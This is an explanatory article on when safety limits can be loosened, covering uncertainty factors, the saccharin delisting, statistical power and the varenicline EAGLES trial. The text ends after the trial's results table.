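# Loosening safety limits when a hazard proves smaller than feared

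## What a safety limit rests on, and four reasons to loosen it

A safety limit is a rule that caps an exposure, restricts an activity or requires a warning or safeguard in order to prevent harm. Governments set many of these rules early, while the evidence is alarming and thin. Years later somebody asks them to loosen the rule by raising it, narrowing it or removing it. The request may rest on new evidence about the hazard or on other grounds. In 2000 President Clinton signed a law ending warning labels on products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. By then researchers had found that the cancers seen in rats did not indicate a danger to people, according to KUNC's *Saccharin sweet now comes without hazardous baggage* (2010), and federal scientists had changed their minds about the sweetener. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule, *Reforming and Modernizing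 the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that would abolish the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), although the agency is keeping its estimate of how cancer risk grows with dose.

### Hazard, risk and dose

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. Hazard is the capacity of something to cause harm, whatever the exposure. Risk is the probability and size of the harm at the exposure people actually have. Drain cleaner is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is lower when it is locked away. Most safety limits reduce risk by preventing or limiting exposure, and leave the hazard itself unchanged.

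The dose-response relationship connects hazard to risk. It describes how the probability or severity of harm changes with the amount of exposure. For many effects the curve is flat at low doses, and the threshold dose is the dose below which the effect does not occur. The glossary in the World Health Organization's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005), a guide for chemical risk assessors, defines it more cautiously as a dose below which an effect "is not observed or expected to occur". This caution is justified because no experiment observes a threshold dose directly. Experimenters give groups of animals a few fixed doses and record which groups fall ill, and the dose-response assessment is often based on only two or three data points.

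Whether a threshold dose exists depends on how the harm occurs. The World Health Organization assumes one for most effects. The exception is damage caused when a substance, or something the body turns it into, acts directly on genetic material. For that damage, assessors generally assume some probability of harm at any dose. Radiation regulators make a similar distinction. Radiation injures skin only above a certain dose, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set its skin limit well below that dose. For cancer, it finds no scientific consensus that a threshold dose exists.

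That room to spare is the margin, the gap a regulator deliberately leaves between a safety limit and the level at which it expects or has seen harm. Risk assessors also speak of a "margin of exposure", which is the ratio between the harmless dose and the dose people receive. If almost nobody is exposed to a substance, its margin of exposure can be enormous even when its limit has hardly any margin built in.

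### How regulators build a limit

A safety limit for a chemical is usually based on the highest dose that did no detectable harm in an animal study. Toxicologists call this dose the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Sometimes every dose tested harmed the animals, so the experimenters have only a lowest harmful dose. *Utilizing uncertainty factors in MRL derivation* (1995), which describes how a US health agency sets its "minimal risk levels", says that the customary remedy is to divide that dose by a further 10 to reach a plausibly harmless one.

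Assessors then extrapolate from animals to people and from the average person to the susceptible one. When the World Health Organization issued its guide in 2005, they had been using default factors for this for more than 40 years. They normally divide the dose that was harmless in animals by 100, which is 10 for the difference between species multiplied by 10 for the variation among people. The same factors both carry out the extrapolation and provide the safety margin, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they argue about whether a limit is too strict.

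For example, suppose animals tolerate 50 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight each day without harm. Dividing by 10 gives 5 milligrams per kilogram, which should be harmless to an average healthy person. Dividing by 10 again gives 0.5, which should be harmless to a susceptible person and becomes the limit. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 35 milligrams a day.

The species factor of 10 is the product of 4.0, for differences in how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a substance, and 2.5, for differences in how the target organ reacts to it. If measurements show that people and the test animals reach the same blood concentration from the same dose per kilogram, the 4.0 becomes 1 and the species factor falls to 2.5.

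| Step (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Default factors | With data on the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dose in animals | 50 | 50 |
| Species factor | 10 | 2.5 |
| Harmless dose for an average person | 5 | 20 |
| Factor for human variation | 10 | 10 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 2 |

The limit has risen fourfold, to 140 milligrams a day for the same adult, with no loss of intended protection. The hundredfold margin below the rats' dose was meant to keep a susceptible person at a harmless dose, and the assessor now has a better estimate of that dose.

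A regulator could also write the same 2 into the rule without any measurements, by arguing that a factor of 10 looks excessive. If the substance did need the full factor of 10, the rule would then permit a susceptible person four times the harmless dose. Readers of the rule could not tell from the figure alone whether the loosening had removed excess margin or protection that people needed.

Research can also lower a limit. The World Health Organization allows the measured value to be anywhere from below 1 to well above the default it replaces. If people in the example had reached eight times the animals' blood concentration, the species factor would be 8 times 2.5, or 20, and the limit would drop to 0.25. A substance may also do harm in more than one way, so even if better data on one effect support a higher limit, another effect can restrict how far the limit rises. Suppose a breakdown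 product of the same chemical damages the liver, animals tolerate 100 milligrams per kilogram without this damage, and nobody has measured the breakdown product in people. The default factor of 100 still applies to the liver, which gives a limit of 1, so the regulator can raise the limit from 0.5 to 1 but not to 2.

The guide describes the factor of 100 as common practice, not necessarily the ideal value. Critics of strict limits often treat it as padding, but Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, question the common assumption that its components represent worst cases. If they are right, "the default is conservative anyway" is a poor argument for raising any particular limit, which would require data on that substance. Even with good data on how widely people differ in their response, somebody must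 still choose whether the limit should cover 90, 95 or 97.5 per cent of them, which the World Health Organization calls a policy decision.

Where no threshold dose exists, dividing by 100 cannot produce a harmless dose. One option is to draw a straight line from the doses at which harm is visible down to zero. If 100 units of exposure cause one extra cancer among 100 people, the line implies a risk of one in 10,000 from 1 unit, and a regulator then has to decide how much risk to tolerate. In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries that involve no radiation. Such a limit can go up because scientists find that the line is less steep or because officials decide to tolerate more deaths.

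### Four grounds for loosening

The World Health Organization separates risk assessment, which estimates the risk, from risk management, which weighs that estimate together with political, social, economic and technical factors. Of the four main arguments for loosening a limit, some concern assessment and others concern management, and good evidence for one argument may be worthless for another.

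One reason to loosen a limit is that the hazard is smaller than people feared. The evidence has to concern the hazard itself, either its dose-response relationship or its mode of action, meaning the sequence of biological steps by which it causes harm. The National Toxicology Program's *Report on Carcinogens, Fifteenth Edition*, the US government's list of substances known or reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in people, has an appendix of substances that the programme has removed from the list, with reasons. The programme removed methyl iodide because an international review had come to regard the evidence against it as equivocal, and two other chemicals because there was insufficient evidence of carcinogenicity. Removal for these reasons does not show that a chemical is harmless.

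A limit may also have become stricter than necessary because exposure has fallen or other safeguards have improved. The same appendix gives two clear examples. Cycasin, a plant toxin, and the pesticide Aramite left the list because no US residents came into contact with them, though neither had become less able to cause cancer. Loosening a limit on these grounds requires measurements of people's exposure or tests of the safeguard meant to protect them, and laboratory studies of the substance cannot replace these. The measurements or tests need to be repeated, because the justification lapses if exposure returns.

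The two grounds can also support each other, as they did for ethyl acrylate, an ingredient of paints and coatings. Rats and mice developed forestomach tumours when experimenters gave them the chemical by tube, in corn oil, at concentrations that badly irritated the tissue. Inhalation and other routes produced no tumours, and even dosing by tube had to continue for more than six months to cause them. Besides this evidence about the hazard, the National Toxicology Program relied on the fact that people are unlikely to swallow high concentrations for long, and it noted that the acrid smell and the irritation tend to drive them away. Measured exposures at work were mostly well below the recommended ceiling of 5 parts per million for an eight-hour day, although one report recorded up to 8 for painters in an unventilated room. The painters were breathing the vapour, not swallowing it, so their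 exposure does not undermine the argument about stomach tumours, but it does show that a statement about typical exposure can easily overlook some people.

The next argument is that the limit costs more than it is worth, even if the risk estimate is right. To support it, an advocate must compare the cost of compliance with the harm it prevents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that its 2026 proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year, the agency itself about $704,000 and state regulators about $244,000. These figures cover only the savings. The harm is the additional dose that people would receive, if any, multiplied by the risk per unit of dose, so calculating it requires an estimate of the hazard. Complaints that a rule is vague are also about cost, since vagueness costs money, but a rule can be made clearer without being weakened.

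Finally, a limit may be hard to keep because rivals do not observe it or because it has lost political support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar argument when it cites global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as artificial intelligence, and a declared national energy emergency, as reasons for urgent action. An advocate of loosening would need evidence that rivals do work without the limit and that loosening it would close the gap, and would also have to explain why a common limit is out of reach. Even if all of this is true, it does not make the people exposed to the hazard any safer.

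Advocates often present the other three grounds as if they were a finding that the hazard is small, because a smaller hazard would mean that nobody has to accept more risk or put a price on an illness, and that the old limit was a mistake science has corrected. The presidential order behind the 2026 radiation proposal, for example, directed the regulator to "adopt science-based radiation limits", according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the order also faulted the existing model of radiation risk for lacking a "sound scientific basis". But the order's declared policy was to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the science, it found insufficient evidence to refute the model and no alternative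 ready for use in regulation. The remaining arguments for dropping ALARA were cost, vagueness and urgency.

The agency is fairly open about this in the proposed rule. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Yet in the accompanying press release, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission promises requirements that "reflect current science", and someone who read only the release could easily conclude that scientists had found low doses to be less dangerous than they had thought.

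A claim about a hazard should not be dismissed because the claimant stands to profit. The manufacturers of ethyl acrylate asked the National Toxicology Program to take their product off the list, and the reviewers could judge the tumour studies on their merits, whoever had submitted them. Interested parties will supply much of the evidence for any loosening. The World Health Organization observes that the amount of data on a substance often depends on its economic importance. A profitable chemical is therefore more likely to get the studies that could replace its default factors, while an obscure one keeps its factor of 100 because nobody has a reason to pay for better data.

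## Saccharin: showing that a cancer found in rats does not apply to people

By 1977 three laboratories had fed sodium saccharin, the form of saccharin used in diet drinks, to two generations of rats, and all three had found bladder tumours in the second generation. They started the parents on the diet before mating and kept the pups on it for most or all of their lives. *Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), a draft review by California state scientists, reports that 7 of 20 males in a Wisconsin laboratory developed bladder cancer on food containing 5 per cent sodium saccharin. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found tumours in 6 of 23 long-surviving males at 7.5 per cent, and that Canadian government scientists found cancers in 8 of 45 males at 5 per cent. None of the males in the comparison groups developed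 bladder cancer.

A diet of 5 per cent saccharin was equivalent to about 800 diet drinks a day, and critics objected that nobody could drink that much. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, defended the dose in *Saccharin Risks* (1977). A laboratory can test only about 100 animals at a time, so experimenters choose doses high enough to cause cancer in at least a tenth of them and assume that lower doses would cause cancer in fewer animals. Saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens detected in rats, but so many Americans consumed it that the highest estimates reached several thousand new cases of cancer a year. The office warned that such extrapolations could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

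In April 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin in food, chiefly diet sodas, and to allow it as a table-top sweetener only if someone could show a medical benefit. A million people wrote to protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin's mostly sweet following*. The Calorie Control Council, which represents the makers of diet food and drink, had run advertisements urging them to write. That November Congress barred the FDA from banning saccharin for two years while further studies went ahead, and it later extended the moratorium several times. It also required a label warning that the product "may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress blocked the ban because the public would not accept it, and had no new evidence that the hazard was small. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program still listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated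 to be a human carcinogen" because of the animal tumours.

### What happens in a rat's bladder

Schoenig and colleagues published the largest rat experiment in 1985. They divided more than 2,000 second-generation males among seven diets to find out how the tumour rate changed with dose.

| Sodium saccharin in food | Rats examined | Rats with bladder tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0 | 0% |
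| 1% | 658 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 3% | 472 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 4% | 189 | 12 | 6.3% |
| 5% | 120 | 15 | 12.5% |
| 6.25% | 120 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 7.5% | 118 | 37 | 31.4% |

Between 3 and 7.5 per cent, the dose increases 2.5-fold and the tumour rate about eighteenfold, so a straight line drawn from the highest dose would overstate the risk at lower doses. Reviewers disagree about where the effect begins. Krowech and colleagues count the increase at 3 per cent as statistically significant, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in its *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010) that it was not. The tumour counts support the first view, because if saccharin had no effect, all eight tumours would occur in the treated rats by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

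The same team also varied the timing of exposure. None of 122 male offspring developed a bladder tumour when their mothers ate the 5 per cent diet during pregnancy but not afterwards, compared with 12 of 120 when exposure began at birth, through the mother's milk, and continued for life.

Over the next 15 years, researchers worked out a mode of action that might explain both results. On this account, large doses of sodium saccharin alter the rat's urine so that a gritty precipitate forms in it. The grit injures the bladder lining, which repairs itself by making new cells, and years of rapid cell division produce tumours.

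The account depends on saccharin not attacking DNA directly, since assessors generally assume that substances which do so have no threshold dose. Lutz and Schlatter gave rats radioactively labelled saccharin, recovered almost all of it unchanged in the urine, and found none bound to DNA in the liver or bladder. Turner and colleagues fed a diet containing 5 per cent saccharin to rats bred to reveal mutations and saw no increase in mutations in either organ. Some other tests were positive. Three of the ten quick laboratory tests that the Office of Technology Assessment commissioned in 1977 gave weak positives, and Suzuki and Suzuki later produced mutations in a line of human cells. But most of the positive results needed very high concentrations, up to 10,000 times those at which standard DNA-damaging chemicals act. At high doses, table salt damaged the chromosomes of hamster cells in much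 the same way.

The best evidence that the urine matters comes from an experiment in which Hasegawa and Cohen fed rats four forms of saccharin for ten weeks, each as 5 per cent of the diet. The rats excreted similar amounts of saccharin in their urine whichever form they ate. The researchers measured the proportion of cells in the bladder lining that were copying their DNA, a sign that they were about to divide. It was 0.55 per cent in rats that ate sodium saccharin, 0.18 per cent with the potassium salt, 0.12 per cent with the calcium salt and 0.07 per cent with plain saccharin acid, against 0.06 per cent in untreated rats. If the saccharin molecule itself had caused the growth, the acid should have raised the proportion as much as the sodium salt did.

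Cohen and colleagues then tested whether they could prevent the effect. They gave rats a known bladder carcinogen for six weeks and a test diet for the next 72. On an ordinary diet, 12 of 39 rats developed bladder cancer, compared with 38 of 39 on 5 per cent sodium saccharin. When the researchers added ammonium chloride, which makes urine acid, to the sodium saccharin diet, only 11 of 40 did. The sodium salt of vitamin C also increased cancers, to 30 of 40 rats, compared with 16 on plain vitamin C. Much of the harm therefore seemed to come from feeding rats large amounts of a sodium salt. Saccharin acid was not quite as harmless as this explanation predicts, since 19 of 40 rats developed cancer at the higher of two doses.

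In 2000 Cohen and colleagues reported that the precipitate was mainly calcium phosphate. It appeared soon after the rats began eating sodium saccharin and did not form in acid urine. Calcium phosphate also killed rat bladder cells in a dish. The injury was visible under an electron microscope. In an earlier experiment, 6 of 10 rats had patches of dead and shed cells after ten weeks on a diet containing 3 per cent sodium saccharin.

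Cell division can lead to cancer because a cell may make an error each time it copies its DNA. Ellwein and Cohen calculated that about a third of all cell divisions in a rat's bladder take place in the first three weeks after birth. Extra division in those weeks, followed by a lifetime on the diet, could explain why rats exposed from birth developed tumours. On this view, exposure in the womb adds little because the fetus's bladder cells are already dividing about as fast as they can.

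### Why people might be different

Cohen and colleagues think that proteins in the urine help the precipitate to form. Male rats excrete about eight times as much urinary protein as females and develop more tumours from saccharin. Males of one strain that lacks the main protein showed no extra cell division on a 5 per cent saccharin diet. According to the National Toxicology Program, several conditions must occur together or in sequence before tumours develop: a urinary pH above 6.5, more sodium, a larger volume of more dilute urine, and crystals or precipitate. The programme judged that rat urine, especially in males, differs enough from human urine that the tumours are specific to rats.

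Experiments on other species support this, within limits. Fukushima and colleagues fed rats, mice, hamsters and guinea pigs a diet containing 5 per cent sodium saccharin for up to 20 weeks, and only the rats showed extra cell division in the bladder. Takayama and colleagues gave 20 monkeys sodium saccharin from the day after birth, some of them for 24 years, and found no tumours, no precipitate and no extra cell division. But the monkeys got only 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, five days a week, while rats on the 1 per cent diet, the lowest dose in the 1985 experiment, got about 400 milligrams per kilogram every day. The monkey study therefore does not show that primates would resist the doses that harmed rats. It is more reassuring about the amounts people swallow, since a person would have to drink roughly ten diet drinks a day to match the monkeys' dose.

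### What the human studies could and could not show

More than 20 research teams compared past sweetener use among bladder cancer patients with that of similar people without the disease. They usually reported an odds ratio, which is 1 when sweetener use is equally common in both groups and above 1 when it is more common among the patients.

Hoover and Hartge Strasser ran the largest of these studies for the National Cancer Institute and published it in 1980. They interviewed 3,010 patients in ten parts of the United States and 5,783 other people matched by age, sex and area. The odds ratio for people who had ever used artificial sweeteners was 0.99 for men and 1.07 for women, and neither figure differed significantly from 1.

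Some subgroups had higher odds ratios. Among white women who had never smoked or worked with known bladder carcinogens, the odds ratio was 2.7 for those who had used a table-top sweetener at least twice a day for ten years or more, and 3.0 for the corresponding use of diet drinks. Among white men who smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, it was 2.62 for those who had three or more diet drinks a day. These figures come from very few people. The 3.0 is based on six patients and seven controls, and the 2.62 on six patients and four controls. Hoover and Hartge Strasser thought the pattern was consistent with a weak effect but did not rule out chance.

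A Canadian study by Howe and colleagues had alarmed regulators three years earlier. Among 480 male patients and 480 matched men, sweetener users had an odds ratio of 1.6 for bladder cancer, and the risk rose with heavier use. Among the women, fewer patients than controls used sweeteners (18 of 152, compared with 30 of 152). Cole (1985), in *Saccharin and bladder cancer*, notes that other researchers later criticised the study severely. Kessler and Clark (1978), in *Saccharin, cyclamate, and human bladder cancer*, compared 519 patients in Baltimore with 519 matched controls and found no significant difference in how often, how much or how long the two groups had used either sweetener. However, they drew their controls from hospitals, where illnesses related to obesity may make sweetener use unusually common, and they left out patients who had already died.

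Researchers also studied people with diabetes, who use more sweetener than most people. Studies covering 27,000 of them found 30 per cent fewer deaths from bladder cancer than in the general population. This comparison is weak because diabetics may differ in other ways that affect their risk. In the Canadian study, for example, fewer of them smoked.

Even good studies of this kind could not have ruled out a small risk. Hertz-Picciotto and Neutra estimated that if people were as sensitive to saccharin as rats, someone who drank more than a dozen diet drinks a day would have a risk of bladder cancer only about 10 per cent above normal, too small an increase for these studies to detect. Their estimate also casts doubt on the alarming subgroup results. If two or three diet drinks a day tripled the risk, people would have to be far more sensitive than rats, and an effect of that size should have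 shown up more consistently. Because the human evidence could rule out only a large risk, the case for loosening depended mainly on the biology of the rat bladder.

### How each body loosened its rule

The FDA withdrew its proposed ban on saccharin in 1991 (Food Engineering, *Congress clears saccharin*, 2003). Little changed in shops, because Congress had never let the ban take effect and products still had to carry the warning label.

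In 1996 the Calorie Control Council asked the National Toxicology Program to take saccharin off its list. Under the programme's criteria, tumours in animals can be enough to list a substance, but reviewers may set them aside if there are "compelling data" that the substance acts through mechanisms absent in people. Two panels of government scientists voted for removal, by 7 to 3 and 6 to 2. In 1997 the programme's outside advisers voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list. The director, who made the final decision, removed saccharin in 2000.

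The programme gave two reasons: the rat tumours seemed to arise by mechanisms irrelevant to people, and human data suggesting a hazard were lacking. It still thought no one could be certain that saccharin was harmless, and it did not rule out a small added risk for heavy users. Its conclusion applied to saccharin "under conditions of general usage as an artificial sweetener".

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, had reached a similar view in 1999. It moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable", a category that does not mean a substance is safe. IARC still found sufficient evidence that sodium saccharin causes cancer in animals, but it attributed the tumours to the precipitate and judged this mechanism irrelevant to people.

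When Congress repealed the warning label in December 2000, the bill's sponsor, Joe Knollenberg, made a stronger claim than any of the scientific reviewers had. He said that research had "decisively proven saccharin's safety", Food Engineering reports.

California's delisting was automatic. *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001), from the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), explains that state law had required the listing because IARC and the National Toxicology Program listed saccharin, so the legal basis disappeared when both reversed their positions. The change covered only saccharin acid. The state's own experts had separately listed sodium saccharin, the salt that people were drinking, and it was still on the list in October 2002, when Krowech and colleagues drafted their review to help those experts reconsider.

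The EPA was the last to loosen its rules, which treated discarded saccharin as hazardous waste solely because of the suspected cancer risk. The Calorie Control Council petitioned against this in 2003, and the agency agreed in December 2010. It accepted the conclusions of IARC and the National Toxicology Program and added its own assessment of how companies generate and manage the waste. It also noted that a lethal dose for rats was at least 14,000 milligrams per kilogram, whereas the criterion for listing acute poisons is a lethal dose below 50. KUNC reports that nobody objected during the public comment period.

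Only IARC and the National Toxicology Program had done the scientific work behind the decisions from 1999 onwards, and they had reviewed largely the same experiments. The decisions therefore do not show that half a dozen bodies had each examined saccharin and cleared it. If the two reviews were wrong about the rat bladder, California and the EPA were wrong too, because they relied on that work.

### The case against delisting

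Michael Jacobson, who ran the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, set out the objections in the group's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. He had spoken at the 1997 meeting where the outside advisers voted to keep the listing. Several cancer researchers also opposed delisting, including Emmanuel Farber, who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on saccharin in 1978.

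Jacobson pointed to tumours in other organs, such as the lungs, ovaries and uterus, which a theory about rat urine cannot explain. The Office of Technology Assessment had already looked into this and found no convincing link between saccharin and any cancer outside the bladder. One two-generation experiment had found an excess of uterine cancers, but the others had not. Still, the large 1985 experiment is weaker evidence about other organs than its size suggests, because the researchers examined organs outside the urinary system under a microscope only if they saw something abnormal with the naked eye.

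The evidence from mice poses a similar problem. In two experiments, researchers implanted pellets of cholesterol and sodium saccharin in the bladders of female mice. In the first, 31 of 66 mice developed bladder cancer, compared with 8 of 63 that received cholesterol alone, and the second gave much the same result. The relevance to people who drink saccharin is unclear, because the pellets caused some cancers without saccharin and nearly all the saccharin had dissolved within a day and a half. The National Toxicology Program conceded that it could not discount the mouse data and said that other researchers should verify them, but it removed saccharin from the list without waiting for that verification.

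Jacobson claimed that the National Cancer Institute study "correlated bladder cancer with exposure to saccharin". This is true only of the subgroups and the heaviest users, and the study did not separate saccharin from other sweeteners. However, a reanalysis by Krowech and colleagues, which combined diet drinks and table-top sweetener, supports the claim more strongly than the small subgroups do. The odds ratio rose from 1.23 at the equivalent of about four diet drinks a day to 1.70 at about seven, a trend that chance would rarely produce, although only 128 patients had consumed that much. The Los Angeles Times cites a 1994 paper, probably based on the same interviews, that found a 30 per cent higher risk in people who consumed more than 1.6 grams of sweetener a day. Heavy users may also have remembered their habits differently after they fell ill, since saccharin was in the news.

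The programme's director had said that decades of further human data showed saccharin to be safe. Jacobson replied that nobody had done a better human study than the one of 1980, and he was right about this too. Since then, scientists had mainly improved their understanding of rats.

The objectors' best argument is that this understanding also had gaps. Female rats lack the protein that supposedly helps the precipitate to form, yet sodium saccharin speeds up cell division in their bladders too. Most experiments on the mechanism used Fischer rats, while most cancer studies used Sprague-Dawley rats. Sprague-Dawley rats showed no bladder changes after a year on a 5 per cent saccharin diet that began at six weeks of age. Nobody had demonstrated the precipitate in newborn rats, although the first weeks of life are crucial under the theory. In one experiment, rats with acid urine developed overgrowth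 of the bladder lining, which should not happen if the precipitate is essential. Krowech and colleagues concluded that the precipitate theory was the leading one, but that nobody had adequately shown it to be correct.

Most of these gaps concern the precipitate, and the argument for loosening the limits holds even if there is some doubt about it. The experiments with different forms of saccharin and with ammonium chloride show that the effect depends heavily on what else is in the urine, whether or not the precipitate is the cause. The dose also matters, because bladder tumours became clearly more common only when sodium saccharin made up about 3 per cent of the rats' diet, far more than people eat. The evidence therefore supports the National Toxicology Program's limited conclusion about ordinary use better than it supports IARC's unqualified statement that the mechanism is irrelevant to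 people.

There is little human evidence about infants, and rats were most vulnerable just after birth. The only human study of exposure that early in life compared Danes born during the Second World War, when saccharin use was high, with those born just before it. The researchers followed them only to age 34, before most bladder cancers appear. For children, the decision therefore relied almost entirely on the theory that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people.

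Jacobson also called the decision a "dangerous precedent", because it could lead to the removal of other animal carcinogens just because there was no proof that they harm people. The National Toxicology Program's criteria guard against this if reviewers insist on compelling evidence about the mechanism. The programme's second reason for removing saccharin, the lack of human data suggesting a hazard, would apply equally to a chemical that nobody had studied.

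### Why cyclamate stayed banned

Manufacturers added cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, to diet foods alongside saccharin in the 1950s and 1960s. Studies in rats linked it to bladder cancer as well, and in 1970 the FDA banned it under a 1958 law on food additives that cause cancer in animals or people. Human studies give little reason to treat the two sweeteners differently. Kessler and Clark found no link between cyclamate and bladder cancer either, and the National Cancer Institute's interviewers did not distinguish between cyclamate and saccharin.

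The difference probably has more to do with law and timing than with toxicology. Once the cyclamate ban took effect, anyone who wanted to put it back on the market first had to give the FDA data showing that it was safe, as US law requires for any additive. Saccharin's makers never had to do this, because Congress stepped in before the 1977 ban could begin. They also had the support of customers, because with cyclamate gone, saccharin was for years the only alternative to sugar. A ban would have left diabetics and dieters with no substitute, whereas in 1970 they could switch to saccharin. Cyclamate's makers also could not rely on the later research on rats, since experiments on the salts of saccharin do not show how a different chemical behaves.

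## How much evidence it takes to conclude that a risk is small

Researchers understand the mechanism of many hazards less well than they understand how saccharin affects rats. For these hazards, the argument for loosening limits is simply that many people were exposed and little seemed to happen to them. The strength of that argument depends on how many people the investigators followed and how much harm they could have missed.

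### Null results, power and upper bounds

A study has a null result when it finds no statistically significant effect. By convention, a difference between two groups is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A null result may occur because the hazard does not exist or because the study was too small to detect it.

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a stated size exists. Suppose 5 per cent of people get a symptom anyway and a drug raises this to 7 per cent. A trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000 has a power of about 47 per cent, so it would miss the harm slightly more than half the time. To reach 80 per cent, a common target, the investigators would need about 2,200 people in each group. If the drug raised the rate only to 5.5 per cent, they would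 need about 31,000 in each. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events*, cite an estimate that only about a fifth of the non-significant results in trials of addiction treatments are evidence of no effect, and the rest are inconclusive.

The upper bound, which is the largest risk still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, is more useful than "not significant". Suppose 5 per cent of people in each group of a drug trial get a certain symptom. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 percentage points fewer cases on the drug to 1.9 points more. With 100 in each group, it runs from 6 points fewer to 6 points more. Researchers in either trial could truthfully report that they found no difference, but the smaller trial's results would be compatible with the drug causing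 the symptom in an extra 6 people in every 100.

When nobody in a study of n people is harmed, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm at about 3/n. If each person has a probability r of being harmed, the probability that all n escape harm is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n. The true rate could still be 1 in 100 after 300 people without a case, or 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. Supporting a claim that the risk is below one in a million would take 3 million people without a case.

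A new drug has usually been given to between a few hundred and 3,000 people before approval, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019). Even if none of 3,000 people had a particular reaction, there could still be up to 1,000 cases among a million later users. This estimate also assumes that the people in the study resemble those who will be exposed later, and that the harm would have appeared before the study ended. If the harm is also common among unexposed people, investigators need a comparison group and many more people. For low radiation doses, they would need too many people for a study to be practicable.

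### Fixing the tolerable risk before the study

In an ordinary test, investigators start from the assumption that there is no effect and look for evidence against it. This suits a manufacturer that wants a null result, since a small study is more likely to produce one. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden. Before the study begins, the investigators state the largest increase in harm they would tolerate. They then run the study, calculate the confidence interval, and conclude that the treatment is acceptable only if the upper bound is below the stated figure. (Statisticians call this figure the non-inferiority margin, which is unrelated to the margin built into a safety limit.)

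Suppose the investigators in the example above had decided to tolerate an increase of 2 points. The trial with 1,000 people per group would pass, because its upper bound is 1.9. The trial with 100 per group would fail, although the two groups did equally well in both trials. A manufacturer that wanted to pass would have to pay for a larger study.

One weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose the tolerable increase, and statistics cannot determine how many extra illnesses are acceptable. Another is that careless measurement can help a harmful treatment pass. If interviewers overlook half the cases in both groups, the difference between the groups is also halved. This helps the manufacturer in a trial meant to show that a drug is safe, although it would hurt the manufacturer in a trial meant to show that the drug works.

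### A trial of the warning on varenicline

In May 2006, the FDA approved varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix to help people stop smoking. The approval rested on trials with 4,690 patients. Most of the trials lasted 12 weeks, and they showed no sign of serious psychiatric effects. Doctors and patients then began to report suicidal thoughts, aggression and erratic behaviour. The FDA issued its first safety notice in November 2007, and in July 2009 it required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. The warning also applied to bupropion, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sells as Zyban to help people stop smoking.

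Individual reports could not show whether the drugs were to blame, because some people become depressed, hostile or suicidal when they quit smoking without medicine. The FDA therefore ordered the two companies to run a trial large enough to measure the risk. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) published the results of this trial, known as EAGLES, in *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*.

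The investigators recruited 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries between November 2011 and January 2015. About half had a past or current psychiatric disorder, most often depression or bipolar disorder. A computer randomly assigned each person to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the investigators followed them for another 12 weeks. Everyone took two sets of pills and wore a patch, so neither they nor the staff knew which treatment was real. At each visit, a trained interviewer asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms. The main outcome was the share of people with at least one moderate or severe event in 16 categories, including agitation, panic, psychosis and suicide. Four symptoms the investigators expected to be more common, such as anxiety, counted only if severe.

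| Smokers | Treatment | People with an event | Difference from placebo (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | Varenicline | 13 of 990 (1.3%) | −1.28 | −2.40 to −0.15 |
| | Bupropion | 22 of 989 (2.2%) | −0.08 | −1.37 to 1.21 |
| | Nicotine patch | 25 of 1,006 (2.5%) | −0.21 | −1.54 to 1.12 |
| | Placebo | 24 of 999 (2.4%) | | |
| Psychiatric disorder | Varenicline | 67 of 1,026 (6.5%) | 1.59 | −0.42 to 3.59 |
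| | Bupropion | 68 of 1,017 (6.7%) | 1.78 | −0.24 to 3.81 |
| | Nicotine patch | 53 of 1,016 (5.2%) | 0.37 | −1.53 to 2.26 |
| | Placebo | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) | | |

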